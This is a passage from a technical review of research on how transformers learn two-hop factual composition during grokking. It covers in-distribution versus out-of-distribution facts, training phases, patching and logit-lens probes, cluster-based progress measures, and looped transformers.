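A model can learn II questions from composed examples alone, even though no training example then names Anna's mother, because many questions pass through the same person. About 19 ID facts lead to Beth and 19 lead on from her, so 361 II questions pass through her, and the training set contains about 137 of them. For any two ways to reach her, such as "Anna, mother" and "Dora, boss", the training set combines both with the same second relation 2.7 times on average (19 × 0.38²), and the answers always agree. If the two led to different people, the answers would almost never agree. The network can therefore learn that "Anna, mother" and "Dora, boss" are interchangeable, which is enough for the second hop even without Beth's name.

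Adding the ID facts shortens the wait considerably. Ye and colleagues left OOD facts out of both runs to make the comparison fair. They attribute the speedup to the hidden state at r1, which single facts and two-hop questions share. Training on "Anna, mother, Beth" confines that state to a region from which the network can read out "Beth", leaving fewer possibilities to search.

Counting stored items, as in the previous section, gives another possible reason. Without single facts in the training set, C_mem has to store 273,600 composed answers, while C_gen has to store 38,000 first hops and 38,000 second hops, so C_mem stores 3.6 times as many items. If the training set also includes the ID facts, both circuits have to store the first hops anyway, and the ratio for the remaining items rises to φ, or 7.2. Both explanations predict a shorter wait, and the experiment can't distinguish between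 them.

A related test shows that the two kinds of example are closely connected. Ye and colleagues removed some ID facts as single facts but kept the composed examples that relied on them. The model never saw "Anna, mother, Beth", only questions that began with "Anna, mother" and other facts that ended in Beth. It still learned to name Beth as Anna's mother, in effect inferring the missing fact from its consequences, and it did so at the same time as it learned to answer new II questions.

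The model has no such flexibility with second hops. Ye and colleagues chose some ID facts and removed every composed example that used them as a second hop. Suppose "Beth, birthplace, Delft" is one of them. The model still memorizes it as a single fact, and the fact still appears in training as a first hop, for instance in a question about which country Beth's birthplace is in. But the model fails when asked where Anna's mother was born. Its accuracy on other questions doesn't drop. The result was the same whether or not the training set included single facts.

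IO questions therefore fail because the OOD fact was never used as a second hop in training, and an ID fact fails in the same way if it was never used as one. Training must include another question that uses the fact as its second hop, a requirement Ye and colleagues call a "query-level training match". It doesn't have to include the test question itself.

The model also answered new II questions more accurately when the fact needed for the second hop had appeared in that position more often in training. Ye and colleagues found this in a copy of the network from early in Phase II, when accuracy was about 50%. (The paper gives this as OI accuracy but presumably means II, since OI accuracy rises later.) In the shared data set, an ID fact serves as a second hop 7.2 times on average, but the number varies by chance. About two thirds of ID facts should appear there between five and nine times,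 and roughly 1,000 should appear at most twice. This variation may be part of the reason why II accuracy climbs gradually, and why it climbs sooner when φ is higher.

Phase III also requires the ID facts. When Ye and colleagues trained on composed examples and OOD facts without them, OI accuracy stayed near chance. They also tested whether a model trained this way could name the bridge entities of its composed examples. Early in training it could name some, but it lost this ability while II accuracy kept rising. The network probably settled on internal labels for the bridge entities that no longer matched their names. The fact "Carl, teacher, Beth" would then have taught it to produce Beth's name, but the second hop needed her internal label.

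Even with all the single facts in place, the ratio of ID to OOD facts matters. Ye and colleagues tried ID shares of 80%, 50% and 30%, with the total number of facts fixed. All three models learned II questions, but only the 80% model went on to learn OI questions. An entity is the object of 20 facts on average, of which 16 are ID and four are OOD at 80%, compared with ten of each at 50%. They think the hidden states from ID facts have to dominate before those from OOD facts join them.

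The comparison can't show where between 50% and 80% the threshold lies, or whether the other two models would have succeeded with more training. Ye and colleagues say they held φ constant, so a model with fewer ID facts also saw fewer composed examples, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mix. But at a share of 30%, the graph contains only six II chains per ID fact, so φ can't have been 7.2 in that run.

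### Whether Phase III counts as transfer

Ye and colleagues call the success on OI questions in Phase III "illusory" and write that the model "cheats". In their view, the model has not learned to use a single fact such as "Carl, teacher, Beth" as a first hop. That fact only teaches it to output Beth's name, whereas composed examples teach it to produce an internal state for Beth that it can use in a further step. They argue that the ID facts tie this internal state to the name, the states from OOD facts drift towards those from ID facts, and the second hop then happens to work on them. The failure without ID facts supports this account.

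The mechanism is plausible, but "illusory" seems too strong. The model can't have stored the answers, because no composed example used the OOD fact. It can't be ignoring r1 either. In the shared data set, h and r2 alone leave about three possible answers on average, and choosing among them at random would be right about 44% of the time. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy above 80%. The model must therefore be using "Carl, teacher" to reach something that its second hop treats as Beth, which is what composing two facts means. One would expect a network to do this through a shared representation of Beth, and Zhang and colleagues treat that representation as the reason the model generalizes.

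The warning about how far the success extends is correct. In an OI question, "Carl, teacher" comes at the beginning, where it was when the model learned it as a single fact, so the lower layers don't have to do anything new. Unlike an IO question, an OI question doesn't require the model to use an OOD fact in a new place.

OI success is also easy to disrupt, as Zhang and colleagues found when they tried to repair the second hop with extra training. After each pass through the data, they trained the upper four layers on all single facts, feeding the input embeddings of the entity and the relation straight into layer 5. IO accuracy rose to nearly 100%, but OI accuracy fell to about 6%, and OO accuracy reached only about 4%. The upper layers had presumably learned to use Beth in the form of her own token's embedding. Composed examples could train the ID first hops to produce that form, but no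 example trained the OOD first hops to do so. In a variant that trained the lower and upper halves separately on the single facts, OI accuracy was 25% and OO accuracy 15%.

### Identity facts

Looped transformers, which apply the same layers more than once, can answer many OO questions. Two studies report OOD composition in a standard transformer after changing only its training data. In *Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained models on identity facts, the examples from the previous section that map each bridge entity to itself. In the simplest setting, these models reached nearly 100% on two-hop questions, while models trained without identity facts failed.

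In that setting, each subject has one bridge entity and each bridge entity has one answer. Lin and colleagues prove for a simplified network that the identity facts make the difference. A small version of the calculation shows why. The entries below are the amounts by which each input raises the score of each output:

| Input | Score for "Beth" | Score for "Delft" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | x |
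| Beth | 1 | 1 |

The single facts require Anna to support "Beth" and Beth to support "Delft". The identity fact requires Beth to support "Beth". No training example sets x, which is Anna's direct support for "Delft". As in the previous section, the cost of the weights is the sum of the table's singular values. For x between 0 and 1, this is

√(x² − 2x + 5)

The value being minimised falls from 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1. Training therefore favours a direct link from Anna to Delft, which gives the right answer to the two-hop question. Without the identity fact, Beth's support for "Beth" is also free. Setting both free entries to 0 already brings the value down to 2, and linking Anna to Delft would not lower it further.

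This direct link is the shortcut described in the previous section, and it doesn't depend on r1. If each subject has nine bridge entities that lead to different answers, a model that ignored r1 would be right only one time in nine. Models with small initial weights stayed above that accuracy, so they must have used r1 to some extent.

Language models may take similar shortcuts. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts, then tested them on prompts that left out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of", which omits the author. For the two-hop questions that the models had learned to answer, fine-tuning had made the correct answer more probable even when the prompt left out this relation.

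*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* tested identity facts on its graph of 200 entities and 20 relations, again without composed examples. Accuracy was zero on both II and OO questions. On this graph, r1 selects one of 20 facts about the subject, so even a model that perfectly learned a shortcut ignoring r1 would be right only about one time in 20. The test doesn't show whether identity facts would help a model that also trains on composed examples, as in the setting where Ye and colleagues found the second-hop limit.

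### Single facts in the second-hop position

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, from October 2026, had more success with the extra format described earlier, in which a placeholder precedes each single fact. The model sees the placeholder, "Beth" and "employer", and has to answer "Fenwick". The training set still contains no composed example with an OOD fact.

The main experiment used 4,000 single facts, 200 of them OOD, and a weight decay of 0.03. At a φ of 12.6, the training set had about 48,000 composed examples, or 66% of all II chains. The OO accuracy of 100% comes from a small test, because a graph of this size has only about 200 OO chains. Accuracy on the full graph was still rising when training stopped. The researchers expect that it would eventually have reached a similar level, but they did not have the computing power to check.

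When only some of the OOD facts appeared in the extra format, the model on the small graph answered only some OO questions. On the full graph, it failed on them altogether within the length of the run. These results fit what Ye and colleagues found when they kept facts out of the second hop. The model apparently has to be trained on each fact in the second-hop position, but a placeholder can replace a real first hop. The extra format adds one example per fact, far fewer than the 7.2 composed examples in which an average ID fact is the second hop in the shared data set.

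Why the method works is less clear. Putting Beth's name in the second position doesn't force the network to look up her employer in the upper layers, because the lower layers already have access to the name. The study hypothesizes that the ID facts link the extra format to the composed examples, but its only evidence for this is accuracy curves. Patching the trained model would show whether it retrieves OOD facts in the same layers as ID facts.

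The study also reports accuracy only for II and OO questions. High OO accuracy suggests that both hops work for OOD facts, at least on the small graph. On the full graph, where OO accuracy remained imperfect, IO and OI tests would show which hop limits the model. They would also show whether the extra format weakens OI performance, as extra training of the upper layers did in Zhang and colleagues' work.

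## Measuring progress by how the bridge entity's hidden states cluster

Accuracy curves show when a model begins to answer OI questions, but not what has changed inside it. Ye and colleagues attribute this new ability to the bridge entity's hidden states, which at first differ from fact to fact and later become more alike. Testing this explanation requires finding where the network holds the bridge entity and measuring how similar its states are.

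### Finding the bridge entity by moving it

To find the place, Ye and colleagues used the strict form of patching described earlier, which requires one particular new answer. They call it cross-query semantic patching, and it uses two questions:

- **Source:** "Anna, mother, birthplace". Anna's mother is Beth, who was born in Delft.
- **Target:** "Finn, neighbour, doctor". Finn's neighbour is Greta, whose doctor is Hal.

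The experimenter runs the source question and copies the layer-5 state at "mother", then runs the target question, replaces the layer-5 state at "neighbour" with the copy, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the copied state represents Beth, the model should now name Beth's doctor, Ines. Any other output, including Hal or Delft, counts as a failure. Ines answers neither original question, so the model can't name her by repeating a stored answer to one of them. The test needs question pairs in which Beth has a doctor. Each entity has only 20 of the 200 relations, so about one random pair in ten would qualify.

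Ye and colleagues tried this swap at every layer and position, using bridge entities from ID facts in Phases II and III and from OOD facts in Phase III. It succeeded mainly at r1 in the middle layers, and they chose layer 5 at r1 as the reference for their other measurements. In Phase I, the swap almost never succeeded.

The 2024 circuit also held the bridge entity at layer 5, and Zhang and colleagues identified the same layer using the logit lens. In their fully trained model, the bridge has a high probability at r1 by layer 5. Above that layer, at the last position, the probability of r2 falls and the probability of the final answer rises, which marks the start of the second hop.

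### A readable bridge is not yet a usable one

The logit lens alone would have led to very different conclusions about Phase I. Ye and colleagues read the layer-5 state at r1 in two ways. Immediate probing applies the logit lens directly to the state. Full-run probing inserts the state into a randomly chosen question, runs the remaining layers, and reads the result. The table gives the share of cases in which each method recovered the correct bridge entity.

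| Source of the bridge | Method | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID facts | Immediate | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| ID facts | Full-run | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| OOD facts | Immediate | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| OOD facts | Full-run | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

ID-derived bridges are already readable in 92.1% of cases in Phase I, because training on single facts is enough to make them readable. The exact figure must depend on when in Phase I one measures it, since the bridge had not yet clearly formed at the early checkpoint that Zhang and colleagues examined.

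Ye and colleagues also conclude that readability doesn't distinguish ID from OOD facts in Phase II, when the model can answer II questions but not OI questions. The full-run figures support this (99.9% against 98.6%), but the immediate figures show a gap of 17.5 points, which closes by Phase III, just as the model starts to answer OI questions. Immediate readability therefore carries some information about Phase III, but it is still a poor guide. Four out of five OOD-derived bridges are readable while the model still fails on OI questions, so it must be missing something else.

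The logit lens can decode Beth from a hidden state that upper layers can't use, because it checks only whether Beth's token gets the highest score. For example, suppose Beth's output vector is (1, 0, 0), and the second and third coordinates affect no token's score. The states (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) then both decode to Beth, but their cosine similarity is only 0.1. An upper layer that has learned to recognize Beth by the second coordinate can use the first state but not the other.

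States can also be usable without being readable. When the training set contained no ID facts, the model gradually lost the ability to name its bridge entities while II accuracy kept rising. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, found the same with a more abstract task. A random table turned the first two tokens of each input into an intermediate token, and a second table turned this and the third token into the answer. Their models trained only on complete inputs with their answers. They learned to handle new combinations, but the logit lens could not find the intermediate token in their hidden states. It could once the training data included 2,500 examples of the first step alone. (That run also used the same table for both steps, so the comparison changes two things.)

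### Cohesion and alignment

Reading a state asks which token it resembles. Ye and colleagues turned to a different property, namely how much the states for one entity resemble each other. For a bridge entity b, let h₁ to hₙ be the layer-5 states at r1 for the n ID facts that lead to b, and g₁ to gₘ the corresponding states for the m OOD facts. The centre of the ID-derived states is

c = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

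and the two scores are

ID cohesion = the average of cos(hᵢ, c) over the n ID-derived states

OOD alignment = the average of cos(gⱼ, c) over the m OOD-derived states

where cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x||y|). The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, whatever their lengths. Ye and colleagues then average each score over all bridge entities.

Take an entity with three ID facts and one OOD fact, and hidden states of two numbers instead of 768:

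| Stage | ID-derived states | OOD-derived state | Cohesion | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scattered | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ID states cluster | (0.28, 0.96), (0, 1), (−0.28, 0.96) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| OOD state joins | (0.28, 0.96), (0, 1), (−0.28, 0.96) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.97 | 0.80 |

All of these vectors have length 1, and the centre always points along (0, 1), so each cosine is the vector's second coordinate. In the first row, the ID-derived states have cosines of 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.33.

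Even unrelated ID-derived states have cohesion above zero, because each one contributes to the centre it is compared with. For n states of equal length at right angles to one another, cohesion is 1/√n. An average entity in the shared data set has 19 ID facts leading to it, so unrelated ID-derived states score 0.23. Unrelated OOD-derived states score 0 because they don't contribute to the centre, so the heights of the two curves are not directly comparable.

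### How the scores move during training

In the main run, cohesion rose along with II accuracy. Alignment began to rise later, along with OI accuracy. Ye and colleagues plotted the states for one randomly chosen bridge entity. The states were scattered in Phase I, the ID-derived ones formed a tight group in Phase II, and the OOD-derived ones moved towards this group in Phase III.

Two curves that rise together are weak evidence, since much else in a network also changes during a long run. Two other experiments provide better evidence for alignment. When Ye and colleagues varied the share of ID facts, alignment and OI accuracy rose together at 80% and both stayed low at 50% and 30%, even though all three models learned II questions. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, OI accuracy rose and fell repeatedly during Phase III, and alignment rose and fell with it. A slow drift unrelated to composition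 is unlikely to produce matching fluctuations.

### How single facts shape the clusters

Because of causal masking, a single fact and a two-hop question have the same hidden state at r1. An experimenter can therefore compute both scores from single facts alone, and training on single facts directly affects both.

The earlier experiment in which the model inferred the missing fact "Anna, mother, Beth" tests clustering without using cosines. Training on other facts, such as "Dora, boss, Beth", had led the output layer to map a certain region of hidden states to Beth. For "Anna, mother" to produce the same name, its state must have moved into that region. Only composed examples could have moved it there, because no other training example contained that pair.

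By contrast, no composed example pulls the state for an OOD fact such as "Carl, teacher" towards the cluster. This state shares only the name it must produce with the ID-derived states, and the example with (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) shows that two states can share a name and have little else in common. Ye and colleagues suggest that frequent training on single facts slowly moves the OOD-derived states towards the cluster, but their experiments don't establish what causes this movement.

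Weight decay is one candidate, because it shrinks whatever the training examples don't require. In their work with identity facts, Lin and colleagues compared the hidden state for a subject and relation with the hidden state for the bridge entity's own token. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights brought the two closer. The states began to converge before accuracy on two-hop questions started to rise, and then closeness and accuracy increased together. But the training data contained no composed examples, and the researchers judged closeness across layers from t-SNE maps, which preserve neighbourhoods better than distances.

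### Tight clusters, wrong answers

The main run shows most clearly that clustering isn't enough. An IO question such as "Who employs Anna's mother?" has the same first hop as an II question, and therefore the same state at r1 and the same cohesion score. Yet late in training the model answers nearly all new II questions and almost no IO questions. Similarly, alignment covers both OI questions, which the model learns, and OO questions, which it doesn't.

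Cohesion can also settle early while II accuracy keeps climbing long afterwards, as happened in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the model has to learn both to form a consistent state for the bridge entity and to use that state for the second hop. In their small model the two abilities developed together, so clustering alone seemed to explain II accuracy. In the larger model the states became consistent first, and the second hop took longer to learn.

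They cite their three-hop experiment as another such case, but their descriptions of it conflict. The data set had 1,000 entities, 100 relations, 8,000 ID facts, 2,000 OOD facts and 120,000 composed examples. A three-hop question has two bridge entities, which they measured at r1 in layer 5 and at r2 in layer 6. In the main text, they report that cohesion stabilized early while accuracy on new all-ID questions grew only gradually. In the appendix, they report that cohesion for both bridge entities rose "in concert" with that accuracy. Until this conflict is resolved, the only clear evidence for the separation comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B. In both descriptions, alignment followed accuracy on questions with an OOD fact only in the first hop. Of the seven question types that involve OOD facts, this was the only one to improve much.

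Phase III is a cleaner test of what clustering contributes. By then the model has learned the second hop from ID-derived states, so success on OI questions should depend mainly on whether the OOD-derived states have joined the cluster. Alignment and OI accuracy match closely in models of both sizes, which is consistent with this.

Ye and colleagues conclude that clustering is necessary but not sufficient, though a result from Chang and colleagues suggests it may not always be necessary. They tested a variant of their task in which the second token influences the second step directly as well as through the intermediate token. Two inputs with the same intermediate token can then have different answers, so the data don't favor merging their states. After 36,000 passes through about 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations, a model reached 96% accuracy on new ones. The researchers found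 almost no clustering when they grouped its states by intermediate token alone, but a lot when they grouped them by intermediate token and second token together.

This model had in effect learned many versions of each intermediate token and could answer correctly from each. A low clustering score can therefore mean that the experimenter grouped the states by the wrong variable. Grouping by bridge entity is the natural choice for an ordinary two-hop question because the second hop depends only on the bridge entity and r2, but the dependence may be less simple in real text.

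### Swapping in another state for the same entity

Cosine similarity doesn't show whether later layers can use two states interchangeably. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly at points throughout training. They took a composed training question, such as "Anna, mother, birthplace", where Anna's mother is Beth, and replaced the layer-5 state at "mother" with the state that another single fact produces for Beth, such as the one at "boss" in "Dora, boss, Beth". If the model still answers Delft, Beth's birthplace, the upper layers can use the state from Dora's fact in place of the one from Anna's.

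A model that had only memorized its training questions would also pass this test, because it doesn't use the state at "mother", so replacing that state wouldn't change its answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the state at the second relation from a different question with a different answer, which removes any trace of a stored "Delft" at that position. As a control, they also replaced the bridge state with random noise. Accuracy dropped, so the model does depend on that state.

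Early in training, swapping in a state from either kind of fact rarely preserved the answer. Swaps with states from ID facts then succeeded more often as II accuracy rose. Swaps with states from OOD facts improved later, as OI accuracy rose. These results come from a separate group's run and a method that intervenes in the computation, and their order matches that of cohesion and alignment.

Zhang and colleagues take the low early success rate as a sign that states for the same entity still differed between contexts, but the swap alone doesn't show this. If the second hop hasn't formed yet, no state for Beth will lead to Delft, however similar her states are. A useful control would keep the question's own state at "mother" and replace only the state at "birthplace". If the model still failed, the cause would be the second hop, not the difference between the states.

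The mid-training result for OOD facts doesn't have this problem. At that point, states from ID facts already lead to the right answer, so the second hop works. States from OOD facts for the same entities still fail, so the states themselves are the likely cause. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that the delay before Phase III comes from how the model represents the bridge entity.

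### Why other entities matter for the score

Cohesion has a weakness that the patching tests don't share, because it compares Beth's states only with one another and never with Greta's. If every state at r1 moved towards one common direction, cohesion would rise for all entities, even though different entities' states would be harder to tell apart.

A component common to all entities can greatly inflate both cohesion and alignment. Suppose it accounts for 90% of each state's squared length, and the rest is unrelated from state to state. Any two states then have a cosine of 0.9, whichever entities they belong to. With 19 ID facts per entity, cohesion is √((1 + 18 × 0.9)/19), or about 0.95, and alignment is about the same. Both scores look excellent even though the states contain no information about which entity is the bridge.

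Chang and colleagues avoid this with a measure they call the intra-inter cosine gap:

gap = (average cosine between states with the same intermediate token) − (average cosine between states with different ones)

In the example with the common component, both averages are 0.9 and the gap is zero. Beth's three clustered states in the earlier table have an average pairwise cosine of 0.92. If Greta's states form an equally tight group around (1, 0), the average cosine between the two women's states is 0 and the gap is 0.92. If Greta's states are the same three vectors as Beth's, that average is 0.95 and the gap is slightly negative. Cohesion is 0.97 in both cases.

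Chang and colleagues used this measure to relate clustering to the training data. As described earlier, a model can learn from composed examples that "Anna, mother" and "Dora, boss" are interchangeable. For each new question, they computed how much evidence of this kind connects it to the training examples. Questions with more evidence had a larger gap at certain layers and positions, and the model learned to answer them sooner. Questions that relied on a table entry missing from the training data showed no clustering, and accuracy on them stayed at chance.

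Given this result, Phase III is unusual. OOD facts appear in no composed example, so they also lack this kind of evidence, but their states eventually join the cluster. Instead, the single fact "Carl, teacher, Beth" links them to the others by name. This fits the earlier finding that the model fails on OI questions if it never trains on the ID facts as single facts.

Chang and colleagues also checked that the clustered states influence the answer, with a graded form of causal tracing. It measures how far a transplanted state moves the probability of the answer that belongs to the other question:

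indirect effect = (p_patched − p_clean) / (p_other − p_clean)

If that answer has a probability of 0.02 in the normal run, 0.92 in the other question's run and 0.47 after the transplant, the indirect effect is 0.5. A graded measure could detect a second route too weak to change the answer, which the 2024 tracing would have missed. Chang and colleagues applied their measure to models that had already generalized and found strong effects where the states clustered.

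The common-component problem could affect the scores of Ye and colleagues, who don't report a comparison between entities, but other results make the extreme case unlikely. The logit lens could distinguish almost all bridge entities, which would be impossible if their states had merged. In their own trained model, Zhang and colleagues averaged the layer-5 states for each entity and plotted the similarity between different entities against how much the facts around them overlap. For overlap in outgoing relations, the similarity stayed close to zero throughout. This suggests that the typical similarity between different entities is small, at least at the end of training.

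In the same comparison, the states of some entities did resemble each other. Similarity was higher when two entities shared more of the subjects or relations that lead to them, or more of the objects they lead to. Zhang and colleagues infer that the states reflect the structure of the graph of facts. But the effects of shared subjects and relations could have a less interesting explanation. If the state for "Anna, mother" still contains some trace of Anna and of "mother", entities reached from the same subjects or by the same relations will look alike. Clusters can be tight enough for the second hop to work even if the states keep some trace of the subject and relation that led to them.

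### A case where relations were measured instead

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *AlignSAE* an internal measure that levelled off before accuracy jumped, which looks like the pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. They trained 20 of these features to stand for one relation each, then checked how often the feature for the correct relation was the strongest. In a GPT-2 model that learned two-hop questions, the correct feature was strongest 38.4% of the time at epoch 10 and 100% at epoch 40. They interpret this as the model organizing its concepts first and only later learning to use them on new questions.

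The experiment shows less than that about bridge entities. The features represent relations named in the question, so a high score doesn't show that Beth's hidden states have clustered. Each question also comes with sentences stating both facts, and the model writes out the bridge entity before the answer. Its second hop can therefore start from a written name, which removes the main difficulty in the experiments above. The two figures also don't show whether the measure changed before accuracy did, because Yang and colleagues place epoch 40 after the jump in accuracy. The claim that the measure changed first depends on their training curves.

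Yang and colleagues' own causal test is more informative. They strengthened the feature for a different relation and checked whether the model gave the answer that relation implies. At the best setting, the model gave that answer 7.86% of the time, even though the features identified the relation perfectly. They attribute the low rate to the model's use of information from many positions, which a change at one position can't redirect. As with the table of readable bridges, an observer can extract the right concept from a state without having found what controls the answer.

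### What a curve can support

Some progress measures change long before a network generalizes. In modular addition, restricted loss began to fall thousands of steps before the network could answer new sums. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) describes regular patterns in the cosine similarities between a network's embedding vectors, which represent its input tokens. These patterns emerged after training accuracy peaked at epoch 300 and were visible long before the network generalized. When the embeddings were frozen, neither the patterns nor the late generalization appeared.

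Other measures give almost no advance warning. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted restricted loss to a task in which a network judges whether two numbers are both even or both odd. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did, although more than 9,000 epochs separated fitting the training set from generalizing in their example run. They detected an earlier change by briefly raising or lowering weight decay at many points in the run and recording how much sooner or later the network generalized. From around epoch 5,000, when accuracy on new pairs was still at chance, stronger decay reliably made the network generalize sooner. This method required 3,310 additional branches of training for one run.

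In the small two-hop model, cohesion and alignment each rise at about the same time as the accuracy they accompany. They give little advance notice, so a flat alignment curve is not evidence that Phase III will never come. The scores can still help locate a failure. If cohesion is high and the model still misses most new II questions, the second hop probably hasn't formed. If II accuracy is already high and OI accuracy is low, alignment is the score to watch, because the second hop works and only the OOD-derived states still have to move into the existing clusters. Neither score is useful for IO or OO questions.

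These readings also depend on measuring the right layer. Ye and colleagues chose layer 5 because swaps succeeded there in models that could already compose facts, so the choice relies on hindsight, as restricted loss does. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their logit-lens analysis at earlier checkpoints, the key layer differed only in the early memorization stage. Low cohesion at the very start of a run may therefore occur partly because the network represents the bridge entity elsewhere or does not yet represent it at all.

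## Models that reuse their layers: a later phase and a different account of it

A standard transformer fails on OO questions because the layers that perform the second hop never learned to look up OOD facts. A looped transformer runs the same layers two or more times, so its later passes can look up any fact that the first pass can, provided the bridge entity reaches them in a form they can use. Looped models learn to answer OO questions, but only long after they have fitted the training set. He et al. studied this last stage and concluded that the model already has a two-step computation, which long training extends to more facts. This differs from the account so far, in which a two-step computation displaces stored answers.

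### A third stage, for OO questions

Kohli and colleagues trained models with four layers and ran those layers one, two, four or eight times per question. They used the shared data set with φ at 7.2 and a weight decay of 0.01, a tenth of the 2024 value. The model that ran its layers once, which is a standard four-layer transformer, never learned to answer OO questions. A standard model with eight different layers, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, also failed. The model with two loops had some success, and models with more loops succeeded sooner. The two-loop model needed about 7,000 passes through the data (roughly 4.3 million steps), and the four-loop model needed about 2,000 (roughly 1.2 million steps). The four-loop model also took fewer hours, although each of its steps takes longer.

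The four-loop model first fitted its training set, then learned to answer new II questions, and began to succeed on OO questions only when its II accuracy was nearly perfect. Kohli and colleagues report that it fitted the training set after around 100 passes through the data and succeeded on OO questions after around 10,000. But elsewhere they give 2,000 passes for OO success in the same model, so the last stage came after between 20 and 100 times as many passes as the first.

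This third stage concerns OO questions, where the looped model has never used either fact in a composition. It is different from Phase III, the last phase a standard transformer reaches, in which the transformer learns OI questions. Kohli and colleagues didn't test OI or IO questions, so their curves can't show when a looped model learns those.

Other groups have found the same ability. When Wang and colleagues made the last four layers of their model share weights with the first four, at a φ of 12.6, OO accuracy rose, though much more slowly than II accuracy. A looped model that Zhang and colleagues trained reached 100% on II questions, 97% on OI, 97% on IO and 84% on OO. (Elsewhere they give about 80% on OI and 60% on OO for a model with shared layers. The higher figures may come from a deeper model, since their deeper looped models did better, and one with only four layers in total reached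 about 10% on OO questions.)

Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, ran each design with five random seeds. A standard 12-layer model never passed 10% on OO questions. A model that ran three layers four times passed 10% with every seed, after 230,000 to 245,000 steps. A model with 12 different layers that read one shared memory at three depths also passed it with every seed, after only 60,000 to 85,000 steps. It was faster largely because it was larger; when Niu matched the number of weights, the looped model was faster. Models that could read the memory only once failed. Looping is therefore only one way to let both hops use the same store of facts.

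Sharing layers doesn't guarantee success either. Zhang and Chen trained a plain looped model with only two to four compositions per ID fact, and its accuracy on OO questions never exceeded 1.2%.

### When the bridge becomes readable

Kohli and colleagues applied the logit lens to copies of the two-loop model saved at each stage. In the first stage, the model answered training questions correctly although the bridge entity wasn't reliably readable at r1, which they take as a sign of memorization. In the second stage, the bridge became readable, and the answers to II questions appeared at greater depth. In the third stage, the same sequence occurred on OO questions. The eight-layer standard model also recovered the bridge in OO questions, but never the answer.

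The first of these observations needs care, because learning the single facts is enough to make the bridge readable in the final state at r1. If the bridge wasn't readable there, the model had not yet learned all its single facts. If it was readable only in the last layers, it came too late for a second hop. So between the first two stages, the bridge may start to appear earlier in the computation rather than appear for the first time.

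The missing second copy of the fact still explains the standard model's failure better than timing does, though Kohli and colleagues think timing explains it too. In their OO questions, the bridge became readable only from layer 7 onwards, which left almost no layers for the second hop. But Wang and colleagues found the bridge at layer 5 in OO questions and their model still failed, so lateness can't be the whole reason.

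Kohli and colleagues also ran a patching test on the looped model. They corrupted the first part of an OO question, restored the original state at r1 in one layer, and measured how far the right answer recovered. Restoring the state in any layer of the first loop had an effect, so the later computation uses the first loop's results at that position.

### A readable bridge in the wrong form

A looped model can recover the bridge in its first loop and still answer the question wrongly. *DiscoLoop* trained a plain looped model on the two-graph data, with 500 entities in each graph and two composed examples per single fact in the practised graph. After the first loop, the logit lens gave the right bridge a probability of almost 1 on both graphs, but the model correctly answered only 71.1% of new questions on the practised graph and 8.3% on the other.

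The same layers had learned all the single facts, so the second loop should have been able to look up the answer. The researchers suspected that the state for the bridge differed too much from the embedding of the bridge's own token, which is where the layers start when they learn a single fact. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.33 on the practised graph and 0.27 on the other. To test the idea, they replaced the state at r1 between the loops with

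(1 − α) × state + α × embedding of the entity that the logit lens reads

and did no further training. The table shows the effect on the unpractised graph. The last column assumes that the two vectors have the same length.

| α | Accuracy on OO questions | Cosine with the bridge's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 25.9% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 0.80 |

This is strong evidence that the model already had both facts and the means to combine them. It lacked only a bridge in the form its layers had learned to start from.

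Zhang and colleagues found much closer agreement in a looped model that could answer most OO questions. On training questions, the cosine between the state at r1 after the first loop and the bridge's embedding was 0.68, against 0.35 at the same depth in a standard model. One layer later, the state's similarity to the one that the bridge's own token produces in the first layer was 0.81 in the looped model and practically zero in the standard one. They argue that shared weights push the two kinds of input towards a common format. The late stage of training could then be the time this takes, at least for facts that no composed example uses.

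### Adding compositions of the missing facts

He and colleagues followed the late stage in a model that reuses its layers, using the shared data set with φ at 18. For OO questions, they recorded whether the model answered correctly and whether they could read the bridge from an intermediate layer with the logit lens. The model fitted its training set by about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to recover the bridge consistently. It then learned to use the bridge to reach the answer, and its performance stabilized only after 1 million steps. So for much of the run, the model could find the bridge in questions it still answered wrongly.

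He and colleagues next asked whether this wait was necessary. Take the OO question "Who employs Carl's teacher?", which leads through Beth to Fenwick. They added OI examples with the same first hop, such as "Where was Carl's teacher born?", and IO examples with the same second hop, such as "Who employs Anna's mother?" These examples covered every OOD fact in the test questions but included none of the test questions themselves. Within 300,000 steps, whenever the model answered a test question correctly, the bridge was readable in an intermediate layer, as in the model that had trained for a million steps. The two models also performed alike when they later had to learn new facts. The researchers conclude that the two-step path forms early for ID facts and that the model needs the long wait to connect sparsely practised facts to it. Long training is therefore worthwhile when compositions are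 scarce, but a developer who can supply enough of them can stop once the model has fitted its training set.

The practical advice follows from the result, but the conclusion about mechanism is less secure because the added examples change what the test measures. After the additions, both facts in "Who employs Carl's teacher?" have been used in the positions where the question needs them, so it is effectively an II question. Even standard transformers learn II questions with almost no delay at φ = 18, so every account in this field, including displacement, would predict rapid success here.

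### "Fake grokking"

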